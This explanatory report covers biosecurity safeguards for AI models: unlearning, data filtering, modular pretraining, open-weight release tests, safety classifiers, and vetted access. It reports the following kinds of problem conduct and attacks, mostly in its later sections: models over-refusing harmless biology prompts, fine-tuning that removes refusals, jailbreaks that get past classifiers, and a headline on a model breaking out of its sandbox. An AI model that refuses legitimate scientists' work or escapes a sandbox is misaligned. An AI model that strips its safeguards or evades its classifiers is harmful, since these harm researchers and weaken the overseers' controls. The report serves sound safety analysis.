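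These methods did well as long as nobody changed the model afterwards, but later work showed that their effects were shallow. Shilov and colleagues found that a small model treated with RMU regained all the biology knowledge it had lost in 50 steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues found that even training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. A company could therefore undo the protection by accident while adapting the model to its own documents.

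Researchers then tried to build unlearning that would resist such changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR, one of the best-known of these methods, out of their comparison because it needed a lot of computation and was delicate to use, and earlier tests had found that it made models less fluent and damaged other abilities. According to a 2023 explanation they quote, such methods fail because further training typically adds a thin "wrapper" over an ability without changing the ability itself.

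Unlearning still has a role as a supplement to data filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking was the only protection that stopped models from using dangerous information supplied with the question, and combining it with filtering gave the best results across attacks. But no combination held up when attackers both trained the model further and supplied the information. Unlearning may still be a reasonable quick repair for a hosted model, whose users can't change the parameters, but it offers little protection for an open-weight model.

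### Keeping the knowledge in removable parts

A newer approach allows some dangerous text in training but controls where the model stores what it learns. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of each layer of a network for biology. During training on text labelled as biology, only the reserved parameters could change. For text labelled as something else, they switched off the reserved part, so the rest of the network learned to work without it. Text with no clear label trained the whole network. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

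The main advantage over filtering is that the method tolerates labelling mistakes. If a filter misses some text, the model learns from all of it. With this method, once the reserved part has begun to specialize, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. The researchers tested this on a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

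The biology test used a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. With the new method, it took 350 training steps to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one, the same number as for a model trained with a strict filter. A model trained with a looser filter took 325 steps, and one treated with RMU took 50. The new method preserved more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment, which the strict filter had removed along with biology, but it needed about 5–6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

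These 350 steps are hard to compare with the 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance* because the steps differed in size. Each step in the Wikipedia experiment contained about 260,000 tokens of biology, against roughly 30,000 in *Deep Ignorance*. The totals were 92 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment and about 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, a much smaller relative gap. The models and tests also differed, so neither comparison shows which method is better.

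Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, puts each kind of dangerous knowledge in a separate module that the developer can switch on or off. They tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and reported that one model could approximate several models, each trained without a different subject. A developer could then offer the public a version with the virology module off and give vetted virologists the full version, without paying to train two models. Before an open-weight release, the developer could delete the module.

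None of this work is ready to use on a model found to pose a serious biological risk today. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on GRAM, has not tested it at the scale of its leading models or applied it to any Claude model. The experiments measured how well models predict text, which may not reflect how much they could help someone with a real task. Anthropic also warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

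### Evo 2 and the limits of missing data

Evo 2, an open-weight model that predicts and generates DNA sequences, shows how this entanglement might arise. Its developers trained it on about nine trillion DNA letters covering all forms of life but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The exclusion seemed to work at first. Evo 2 was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses, which researchers took as evidence that it had learned little about them.

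Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, examined the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 with a set of tests called BioRiskEval. One test measures how closely the model's ranking of mutations matches laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Evo 2 scored 0.034 as released and 0.164 after further training that took about 29 hours of GPU time. The second score was close to that of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not excluded the viruses that Evo 2's developers had left out.

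Evo 2 already had some of the ability. Without training it further, the researchers reached a score of 0.159 on almost the same data by analysing the model's internal activity instead of its ordinary output. A similar analysis predicted how harmful different strains of one virus are with a correlation of 0.46, which was 77% better than the same analysis of a language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences. This second result is based on only 369 examples, so it needs repeating on other viruses.

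A third test measured how well the model handles the sequences of viruses that infect people. For some groups of viruses, less than an hour of further training on one GPU brought the model to the level it had reached on harmless DNA. For others, much longer training brought little or no improvement. Data filtering therefore worked for only some of the groups.

The recovered abilities were weak. A rank correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings, and matching ESM 2 is less alarming because ESM 2 is also poor at the task. Scale AI, several of whose researchers worked on the study, considers Evo 2's predictions too modest and unreliable to weaponize easily. A separate study that Chan and colleagues discuss also restored some of the missing ability through further training, again with modest results. Still, it is worrying that the exclusion would do so little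 to protect a more capable successor.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering lasted so much longer in *Deep Ignorance* because it works on precise facts, which appear in only a small share of documents, but fails on general tendencies. In their tests, for example, models trained without toxic text did not consistently resist hostile training better than ordinary models. The same reasoning may apply to Evo 2, since a model can learn general patterns from other organisms that also hold for viruses. If so, filtering should be more useful against a novice who needs particular facts than against a skilled team that wants help designing something new.

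### Deciding whether to release the parameters

Refinement is the only safeguard that comes with each copy of an open-weight model, and copies spread fast. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that by July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were general-purpose systems less than a year old.

In 2026 a team at RAND, an American research institute, tested several open-weight models and found them quite comparable in ability to frontier models. Steph Guerra, who led the work, described removing their safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost", within reach of many capable actors. She was unsure whether anyone would ever build safeguards that resist tampering. She also stressed that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack. RAND's finding means that the developer of an open-weight model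 should assume attackers will have a version without refusals, but it doesn't show how much that version would help them.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested what an attacker could do by modifying it. Wallace and colleagues played the part of an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to remove the model's refusals and make it as good as they could at biology and web searching.

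OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) asks whether an attacker could alter the model enough to reach the High threshold, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI compared an altered version with o3, which it had judged to be below High. On the company's own biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on all the others. It also did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that it had not reached High.

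OpenAI found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The altered version of gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model, but only by a small margin. In outside tests with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 (a leading open model of the time) with web browsing. OpenAI had not given the competing models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

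This test is much better than counting how often the released version refuses, but it leaves an uncertain margin of safety. Only a month earlier, when OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, it had argued that its previous models were already on the edge of that threshold. A model that can be brought to roughly the level of o3 is therefore not clearly far from danger, and attackers can combine it with better tools and data for years after its release.

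Comparing new models with existing open models creates a further problem, because capability can rise through a long series of small increases that each pass the test. Meta used such a comparison to justify releasing a coding model, which its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found performed at or below the level of similar open models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with twelve open models and rates its effect on the risk of biological weapons as limited. Both comparisons include gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released partly because existing open models were almost as capable. To prevent a gradual rise, the developer also needs an absolute limit, such as the High threshold in OpenAI's first question.

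Most developers of open models do much less testing than this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices suited to the particular risks of open-weight models and reviews 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

There is also a serious argument for releasing even dangerous models. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an online essay, estimates with great uncertainty that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons might cause 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Its author thinks the benefits would be larger, mainly because open models reduce the later risk of humans losing control of AI, but would not campaign for their release, given the certain harm and uncertain benefit.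 The benefit is even harder to measure than the deaths, and a company that publishes such a model would impose this risk on people who had no say in it, so the argument seems too weak to justify release.

If the altered model reaches the threshold, the developer should either keep the parameters private and offer the model only as a hosted service, or remove the ability and test again. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks covering three abilities, recommends restricting one ability for everyone and offering the other two through tiered access. Tiered access requires a hosted model or separate versions for different users.

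### When refinement is enough, and why to test again

Refinement can be enough for an open-weight model if the altered version stays well below the threshold even with web search and other tools. It is most likely to be enough when the danger comes from a narrow set of facts that the developer filtered out before pretraining. It is not enough when the danger comes from general skill in biological design, when the likely attackers are experts with access to the literature, or when the model's only protection is refusal training. A developer of a hosted model can be less strict about refinement because it can also filter requests and check users.

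The developer has to repeat the evaluation after any refinement, because refinement can backfire. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching their filtered models false information about dangerous biology. They used another AI model to rewrite thousands of documents to include errors, then added these documents near the end of pretraining. This often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

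The new evaluation should also be harder than the old one. If a model has been trained to refuse, testers need a version that doesn't, because a low score may otherwise mean only that the model declined to answer. If the model has been filtered, testers should give it relevant documents and a search tool. A low score on ordinary output is not enough when outsiders will have the model's parameters, as Evo 2 shows.

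Testers should use several kinds of measurement as well. On the public version of the WMDP biology test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so a model with no relevant knowledge can appear knowledgeable. In the work on Evo 2, further training greatly improved the model's handling of one type of virus but barely changed its ability to predict how harmful the strains were. Either measurement alone would have been misleading about the training's effect.

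The developer should test the model on ordinary biology at the same time, to see what legitimate users have lost. It should also repeat the whole evaluation after any later round of training, even one unrelated to biology, because routine training can undo a safeguard. With an open-weight model, users will do this later training themselves, so the developer has to simulate it before release.

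## Filtering requests and answers on a hosted model

If tests find that a finished hosted model poses a serious biological risk, the developer can filter its requests and answers with a safety classifier instead of retraining the model. This is usually the fastest response, because the developer can retrain a classifier within hours. But nearly everyone who asks a model about biology has a harmless purpose, so even a filter with a low error rate can block far more scientists than attackers.

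### Building and running a classifier

Anthropic trains its filters from written rules that it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with lists of forbidden and permitted subjects in ordinary language. In the paper's example about chemical weapons, the permitted list includes common medications and high-school chemistry. This list is essential for reducing wrongful blocks, because the classifier needs examples of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

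Next, the researchers turn the rules into training data. A language model that has not learned to refuse requests writes questions and answers for every category on both lists. The researchers discard any refusals, then automatically translate and rephrase the examples and add simulated attempts to get past the filter. They also mix in a large pool of harmless requests and answers from contractors.

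Finally, they train language models to sort these examples. In the 2025 system, one classifier checks the request before the main model replies. A second checks the answer as it appears and estimates, after every word or piece of a word, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, instead of waiting for a check at the end.

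The developer chooses the threshold. Lowering it blocks more dangerous answers but also more harmless ones. Developers often start from the refusal rate they will accept. For example, Anthropic's researchers set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and then measured how well each one resisted attack.

When the classifier flags an exchange, the system can refuse to answer or fall back to a less capable model. People are too slow to check each answer before the user sees it, so human reviewers later look at accounts that automated systems have picked out. The developer can then ban the user and, in an extreme case, inform the police.

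### The layers around Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic added classifiers of this kind to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, in addition to training the model itself to refuse. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes further safeguards. Slower, more powerful classifiers check traffic afterwards for signs that someone has got past the first ones. Outside researchers can earn between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer most questions in a forbidden area. Anthropic also pays specialist firms to watch public forums and black markets for such techniques and for access keys stolen from customers exempted from the filter.

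Before the release, Anthropic tested the classifiers on 25 harmful biology questions, disguised in many known ways to make about 10,000 examples. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. They also blocked every request from an internal trial in which people had planned an attack. They blocked less of two public sets of biology questions, stopping 64.6% of the WMDP questions and 72.3% of a set about troubleshooting virology experiments. Anthropic had not expected to block everything in these sets, because they leave out the most dangerous material. The second figure suggests that virologists could have many of their questions blocked, even though Anthropic described the filter as covering a narrow range of information.

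The arrangement depends on attackers needing many answers. Anthropic expects a person without expertise to need dozens over weeks or months, so a gap in the filter does limited damage if the company closes it quickly. It predicted that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. The company acknowledges that its protection is weaker if a little help is enough. That is a serious limit if the likely attackers are skilled, since an expert may need only a few answers.

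A developer can quickly update its filter to block a newly reported attack. In Anthropic's tests, training a new classifier on variations of the attack took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though putting it into service could take days. When the researchers trained a classifier on the earlier half of a collection of attacks, the success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions it blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A developer that keeps patching its filter after each new attack may therefore block more and more harmless biology questions, though Anthropic thinks that adding harmless examples to the training data would probably solve the problem.

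OpenAI based the safeguards for ChatGPT agent, released two months after Opus 4, on three levels of help with biology. The first and most serious level is help that has almost no use except in making weapons. The second is practical help with high-risk dual-use biology, and the third is general scientific explanation. OpenAI trained the model to refuse everything at the first level and never to give detailed, usable instructions at the second.

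Two automated checks run on the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer. A fast classifier first checks whether the exchange concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines which level of the classification the content belongs to and whether the user may see it. Checking only the user's messages would miss dangerous material that the agent finds on the web.

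OpenAI published error rates for both checks. The fast classifier caught 96% of biology content, and 74% of what it flagged was about biology. A mistaken flag at this stage does little harm, because it only leads to a closer look. On a deliberately hard test, the reasoning model caught 84% of the content it should have blocked, and 65% of what it flagged should have been blocked. OpenAI accepted these wrongful blocks in order to miss less. The 65% would be far lower in ordinary use, where dangerous requests are a tiny share of the total.

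On the hardest prompts from biologists acting as attackers, the model gave a safe response 88% of the time without the filters. If the reasoning model's 16% miss rate were independent of the main model's 12% failure rate, about 2% of such prompts would get past both, but the real figure could be higher. FAR.AI, a safety research organization that spent 40 hours testing the agent, warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure. It still found the agent more resistant than the other models it had tested in a comparable way.

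The last layer acts on accounts. Automated systems and human specialists look for users who keep seeking help with a biological threat, including people who return under a new account, and OpenAI may report extreme cases to the police. To test this process, the company ran two days of its testers' traffic through it. The process put every active tester in the queue for high-risk review, and staff banned their accounts. The exercise shows that OpenAI can find people who behave like determined attackers, but it gives little evidence of how the process would treat a virologist with an unusual project.

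### What better classifiers cost

The first published constitutional classifiers were effective but expensive. In a test of classifiers covering chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues used kinds of attack that were not in the training data. The model refused only 14% of these attacks without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts by invited testers, but Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that it refused too many harmless requests. In a public contest that followed, 339 people got past the filter on the first of eight questions. Four of them got past it on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work.

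*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Its first stage, called a probe, checks the main model's internal activity for signs of dangerous content while the model writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to produce this activity anyway. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which classifies the question and the answer together. The older system had classified them separately, and some attackers had exploited this.

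The first stage can be oversensitive without annoying users, because the exchanges it flags are only sent to the second stage for a more careful reading. The two stages also tend to make different mistakes. The system makes the final decision by combining their scores, with slightly more weight on the probe.

| Measure | First system (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack | Refused over 95% of new attacks, against 14% without classifiers | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts; no technique that answered all eight test questions in useful detail |
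| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of requests |
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | About 3.5% of what the researchers' version of the older design needs |

Most of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% must have come from changes other than the new design, such as where the researchers set the threshold. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of requests, and two intermediate designs refused just under 0.04%, less than the final one. The reduction in computing power is much more clearly due to the design. The older design had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, about 3.7 times the successor's rate, but the successor's rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single weakness.

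Both refusal rates are also shares of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology. If one request in a hundred concerns biology and every refused request is among these, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% means that the filter refuses 5% of biology requests. The rate among virologists could be much higher still. To learn how its filter affects scientific work, a developer has to measure refusals among scientists.

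### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic began its largest experiment with filtering in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. Its earlier filters had been narrow, but it had grown more concerned about skilled teams, so it launched Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost every biology question to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

Anthropic reported at the time that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. This figure covered all subjects, including programming and office work, so it is almost no help in estimating how often biology sessions involved one. If 3% of sessions had been about biology, all of them could have involved a fallback and the figure would still have been correct.

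Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains why the company released the model with a broad filter. A precise classifier takes time to build, because developers have to reduce both wrongful blocks and missed threats while making it hard to bypass. Waiting until that work was much further along would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic preferred to give everyone else the model at once and narrow the filter later.

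A broad filter left biologists roughly where a delay would have left them, at least in their biological work, because a delay would have kept everyone on the weaker model. But releasing the model with a filter was less safe than delaying it. Attackers can look for ways past a filter on a public model, but they can't query a model that the company has not released, so Anthropic was relying on the filter to hold.

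Biologists still had reason to complain. Anthropic wrote that it knew the launch filter would frustrate legitimate users and produce many false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Falling back to a weaker model makes these mistakes less serious because the user can still get an answer. But the weaker model has its own safeguards and may refuse the same question. Even if it answers, a researcher who pays for the most capable model cannot use it for her own subject.

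Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes how this works for users. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, which may trigger another fallback because the original question is still in the conversation. The filter also checks files, search results and the model's stored memory of the user, so a researcher can lose access because of a document she attached. Users who would rather rewrite a question than get a weaker answer can turn off automatic switching. Software that uses the model through the API receives a refusal unless its developer has set up a fallback.

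Anthropic charges for biology requests even when the filter stops them before the model writes anything. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives. Making repeated attempts expensive is sensible, but scientists also pay when the filter wrongly stops their requests.

Anthropic replaced the filter in early August. It rewrote the constitution over several weeks to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and generated new training data from the revised rules. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

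Most of the benefit went to people with everyday questions. Fable 5 can now help users interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms or study biology, and it can give doctors and nurses more support with clinical work. The filter still catches requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, which now fall back to Opus 5, a newer model. Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If the new filter cut fallbacks from 1,000 to 150, for example, a student may never see one again, but a virologist whose requests caused many of the remaining 150 may notice no difference.

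Anthropic deliberately blocks dual-use requests as well as clearly harmful ones, along with a safety margin of requests that are very probably harmless. The August update narrowed the margin but left the dual-use block in place. As an example of dual-use research, the company cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Better training data can teach a classifier to recognize a question about a blood test, but it can't show what someone who asks about a toxin intends.

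The announcement includes a figure for the fall in fallbacks but not for the share of dangerous requests that the old and new classifiers miss. Without the second figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier became more precise or whether Anthropic also accepted more risk.

### Errors in both directions

Reports from ordinary use describe both kinds of mistake. GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, reportedly gave some users dangerous answers. Safeguards have also reportedly blocked staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. Such incidents show that errors are possible, but not how common they are. To measure that, testers need a fixed set of requests and must decide in advance which ones a model should answer.

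*BioTIER* provides a set of 542 prompts written by fifteen specialists with doctorates. SecureBio, which developed the test, thinks models should refuse 249 of them for everyone and another 149 for everyone except verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, though many are close to dangerous subjects, and models should always answer them. The researchers put each prompt to 52 models ten times and counted any substantive answer as compliance. They counted a refusal whether it came from the model or from a filter around it.

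| Model | Refused prompts it should refuse for the public | Answered harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | About 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | Close to 100% |

GPT-5 answered more than a quarter of the requests that SecureBio's specialists would keep from the public. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered very few of those, but it refused nearly one in four harmless ones. Most of the 52 models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts. Excessive refusal is mainly a problem with Anthropic's most heavily protected models.

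The wrongful refusals clustered in the subjects closest to the boundary, which SecureBio takes as a sign that the models misjudge hard cases rather than reject biology in general. This explains how a company can truthfully report that its filter stops one request in 2,000 while a test finds refusals of one harmless prompt in four, because the company counts requests from all users and the test uses only difficult ones. Scientists in sensitive fields ask questions much more like those in the test.

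A model can be made safer without more wrongful refusals. When the researchers retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, some weeks after the first test, it refused 73.5% of the restricted prompts, up from 45.5%. Its performance on the harmless prompts barely changed. Nearly all of its refusals in the second test came from a filter in the API, while none had in the first, so a new or stronger filter probably caused the improvement.

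Other models became more permissive over the same period. GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and xAI's Grok 4.20 from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. A developer can change a filter at any time without announcing it, so a test result for a hosted model may be out of date within weeks.

A single subject, which SecureBio does not name, accounted for over 40% of the restricted prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt about it. This kind of finding is useful to developers because a category missing from the written rules leaves the same gap in everything trained on them, and adding it is far easier than making the whole filter stricter.

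These scores measure only refusal policies, not overall risk. The test does not check whether an answer is correct or would help anyone, and it does not include attempts to bypass safeguards. It also depends on SecureBio's view of which questions a model should refuse. A developer that deliberately answers some dual-use questions will get a lower score for a choice that many biologists would support.

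Filters on the best models also protect less when people can get the same help from other models. The researchers found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone usually answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the lead of closed models over open-weight ones at only about four months. A filter on a new model can still be useful, because the most dangerous help may be what older models can't provide. But blocking a question that any open model answers correctly hinders scientists somewhat and does very little to stop attackers.

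### Why rare attacks lead to many wrongful blocks

When malicious requests are rare, nearly all the requests that a very accurate filter blocks can be harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer receives one million biology requests, ten of them malicious, and that its filter catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. The filter would block about 10 malicious requests and 10,000 harmless ones.

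If ten of a million requests are malicious, the classifier stops 9.9 of them on average. It also blocks 1% of the 999,990 harmless requests, or about 10,000. About one in a thousand blocked requests is therefore malicious.

| Situation | Harmless requests blocked | Malicious requests stopped | Harmless blocks for each malicious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter wrongly blocks 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | About 1,000 |
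| The filter wrongly blocks 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | About 100 |
| It wrongly blocks 1%, but vetted users, who send 90% of the harmless requests, are exempt | 1,000 | 9.9 | About 100 |
| The same, but one malicious request comes from a vetted account | 1,000 | 8.9 | About 110 |

Improving the catch rate changes much less. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% would stop, on average, only 0.09 more of the ten malicious requests. If this required raising the rate of wrongful blocks from 1% to 2%, the developer would block another 10,000 harmless requests. That could still be worthwhile if one answer were enough to cause a catastrophe, but it would be very hard to justify if an attacker needed dozens.

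The example also shows why people cannot check every flag. If a specialist needed five minutes for each blocked request, 10,000 of them would take more than 800 hours. A fallback takes less staff time and replaces the refusals with weaker answers, most of which may be good enough.

Counting blocks per account separates attackers from legitimate users much better than judging each request alone. A biologist who sends 100 harmless requests, each with a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, can expect one block and has only about a one in 300 chance of five or more. Someone who sends 30 malicious requests to a classifier that catches 99% will have nearly all of them blocked. If any account with five blocks were flagged for human review, the attacker would be flagged and almost all biologists would be left alone.

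This calculation incorrectly assumes that wrongful blocks fall at random. The filter on Fable 5 blocks virology requests because of their topic, so a virologist may have more requests blocked in a morning than most biologists do in a year. Her count of blocked requests looks just like an attacker's. A reviewer can often tell from the rest of her work that she isn't an attacker, but a skilled attacker would try to make his work look like hers.

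Vetting has an advantage over a better classifier here because it adds information missing from the request, such as where the user works and what the project is for. In the table, exempting vetted users reduces wrongful blocks as much as making the filter ten times more precise. But if the approved users are mostly people whose questions the filter rarely blocked, wrongful blocks will hardly fall. An attacker could also steal an exempt account or obtain one by deception.

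## Restricting access to vetted users

Anthropic and OpenAI run vetted-access programmes for advanced biology, in which they relax some safeguards for approved users. The programmes are new, so the arguments for them still depend more on their design than on results.

### Designing a programme

The developer first has to decide how many levels of access to offer and what each one includes. SecureBio's BioTIER test gives a rough idea of how much more vetted users might be allowed to access. Of the prompts its specialists would withhold from the public, they would allow 37% for verified researchers.

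Anthropic in effect has three levels of access for biology. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, whose biology filter sends most biology research requests to a weaker model. Projects that win an Anthropic grant for rare-disease research use generally available models and may be eligible for exemptions from the filter. Vetted life scientists can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but fewer restrictions.

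The company's cybersecurity programme has more explicit tiers. Under Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*, individual subscribers and small teams can get only a defensive tier, while large customers can apply for every tier. On a team plan, approval covers every user, but on an enterprise plan an administrator assigns access by role. Role-based access is much safer for biology, because approving one virologist should not also give her whole department access.

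The checks on identity, institution and purpose each stop different people. An identity check can stop an impostor who uses a real scientist's name, but not a scientist who applies under her own. An institution check confirms that her laboratory is real, has biosafety rules and has someone in charge who could discipline her. A purpose check commits her to a particular project, so the developer can compare her later requests with it.

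OpenAI combines the last two. Its *Life science research special access program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. For biological defence work, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) gives priority to projects that are small enough to evaluate and whose results experts will review.

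Once a developer has approved a user, it should lift only the safeguards that block her project. A group that designs gene therapies may need help with viral shells but has no obvious need for help with toxins. Anthropic's original plan was less targeted. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, selected researchers would use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity ones. The later version seems more cautious. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, describes reduced biology safeguards for vetted users, with classifiers still checking their requests.

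OpenAI also bars all approved users in its biodefence work from planning, carrying out or troubleshooting dangerous gain-of-function research, as defined by a US executive order. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The rule is hard to enforce because a vaccine project can involve many of the same questions.

### Keeping records and withdrawing access

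Some misuse is visible only when someone looks at many requests together. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one request or spread a project over many harmless-looking questions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason the company has, since June 2026, kept requests and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. The rule covers the public Fable models as well as Mythos, and applies even to business customers whose contracts had previously let them leave no record.

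Automated systems scan the stored conversations for signs of harm. By default, no employee can read them. If a system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and each time they do, the system records it in a log they cannot change. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Thirty days is short for a biology project. If someone spreads 40 worrying requests evenly over 200 days, any 30-day period contains about six, so an alarm set at ten requests would never go off. A lower threshold would help, but it would also flag more innocent virologists. A developer could keep a brief record of the subjects each vetted user asks about for as long as their approval lasts, without storing every conversation.

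OpenAI reserves the right to narrow or revoke access as circumstances change. It would also make sense for approval to expire when the project ends, because people change jobs and laboratories change direction. But revoking access doesn't take away what a user has already learned, so a developer has good reason to monitor new accounts closely and to grant access to the most sensitive capabilities last.

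### What has to hold for vetting to work

A thief who copies a model's parameters, or weights, can run it without an account, a filter or any record of use. Vetted access therefore depends most on protecting the weights. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights and a rule that two people must authorize access to them.

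The speed limit works because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. If the weights take up a trillion bytes and the connection carries a million bytes a second, copying them takes more than 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice. An answer of several thousand bytes takes a fraction of a second to send.

Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at attackers without a state's resources. In 2024, RAND researchers described five levels of security for model weights. The highest is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

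Vetting users and blocking biology for everyone both act only on the hosted service, so anyone who stole the model's weights could bypass either. Poor security is therefore a reason not to build or keep a dangerous model, but not much of a reason to prefer blocking to vetting. The exception is a vetting programme that installs the model at partners' sites, because each extra copy is another that could be stolen.

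The developer must also prevent approved users' access from passing to anyone else. Suppose a programme has 10,000 users, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of turning out to be malicious and a 1 in 1,000 chance of having their account stolen. The chance of at least one malicious user that year is about 10%, but the developer should expect ten stolen accounts. With 500 users, the chance of at least one malicious user falls to about 0.5%, and the expected number of stolen accounts falls to one every two years.

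On these invented figures, preventing account theft matters far more than vetting people better. Named accounts, physical security keys and connections limited to the institution's own network may do more good than another reference letter, and they are less intrusive. On the same figures, each expansion of a programme adds risk, even if the new users are as trustworthy as the old ones.

For vetting to work, the public model's filter must also be hard to bypass. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so anyone who can reliably bypass Fable's filter doesn't need to apply for Mythos. Even then, vetting adds little protection if attackers can get equally good help from an open-weight model, whose users nobody can check.

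### The programmes in operation

Anthropic took about five months to turn a plan into a programme that scientists can apply to. It announced the plan in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In August it reported that it had enrolled the first participants in the programme, which it was developing with the US government. When it launched its next models on 1 September, it said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it expected to open enrolment soon. A few days later, IntuitionLabs described the programme as an invitation-only trial. By November organizations could apply through what is now called the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

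OpenAI organized its effort around GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for biology, drug discovery and medical research that it introduced in April 2026. In May it announced Rosalind Biodefense, which gives trusted developers access to build tools against biological threats. By June it had started a separate access route for governments.

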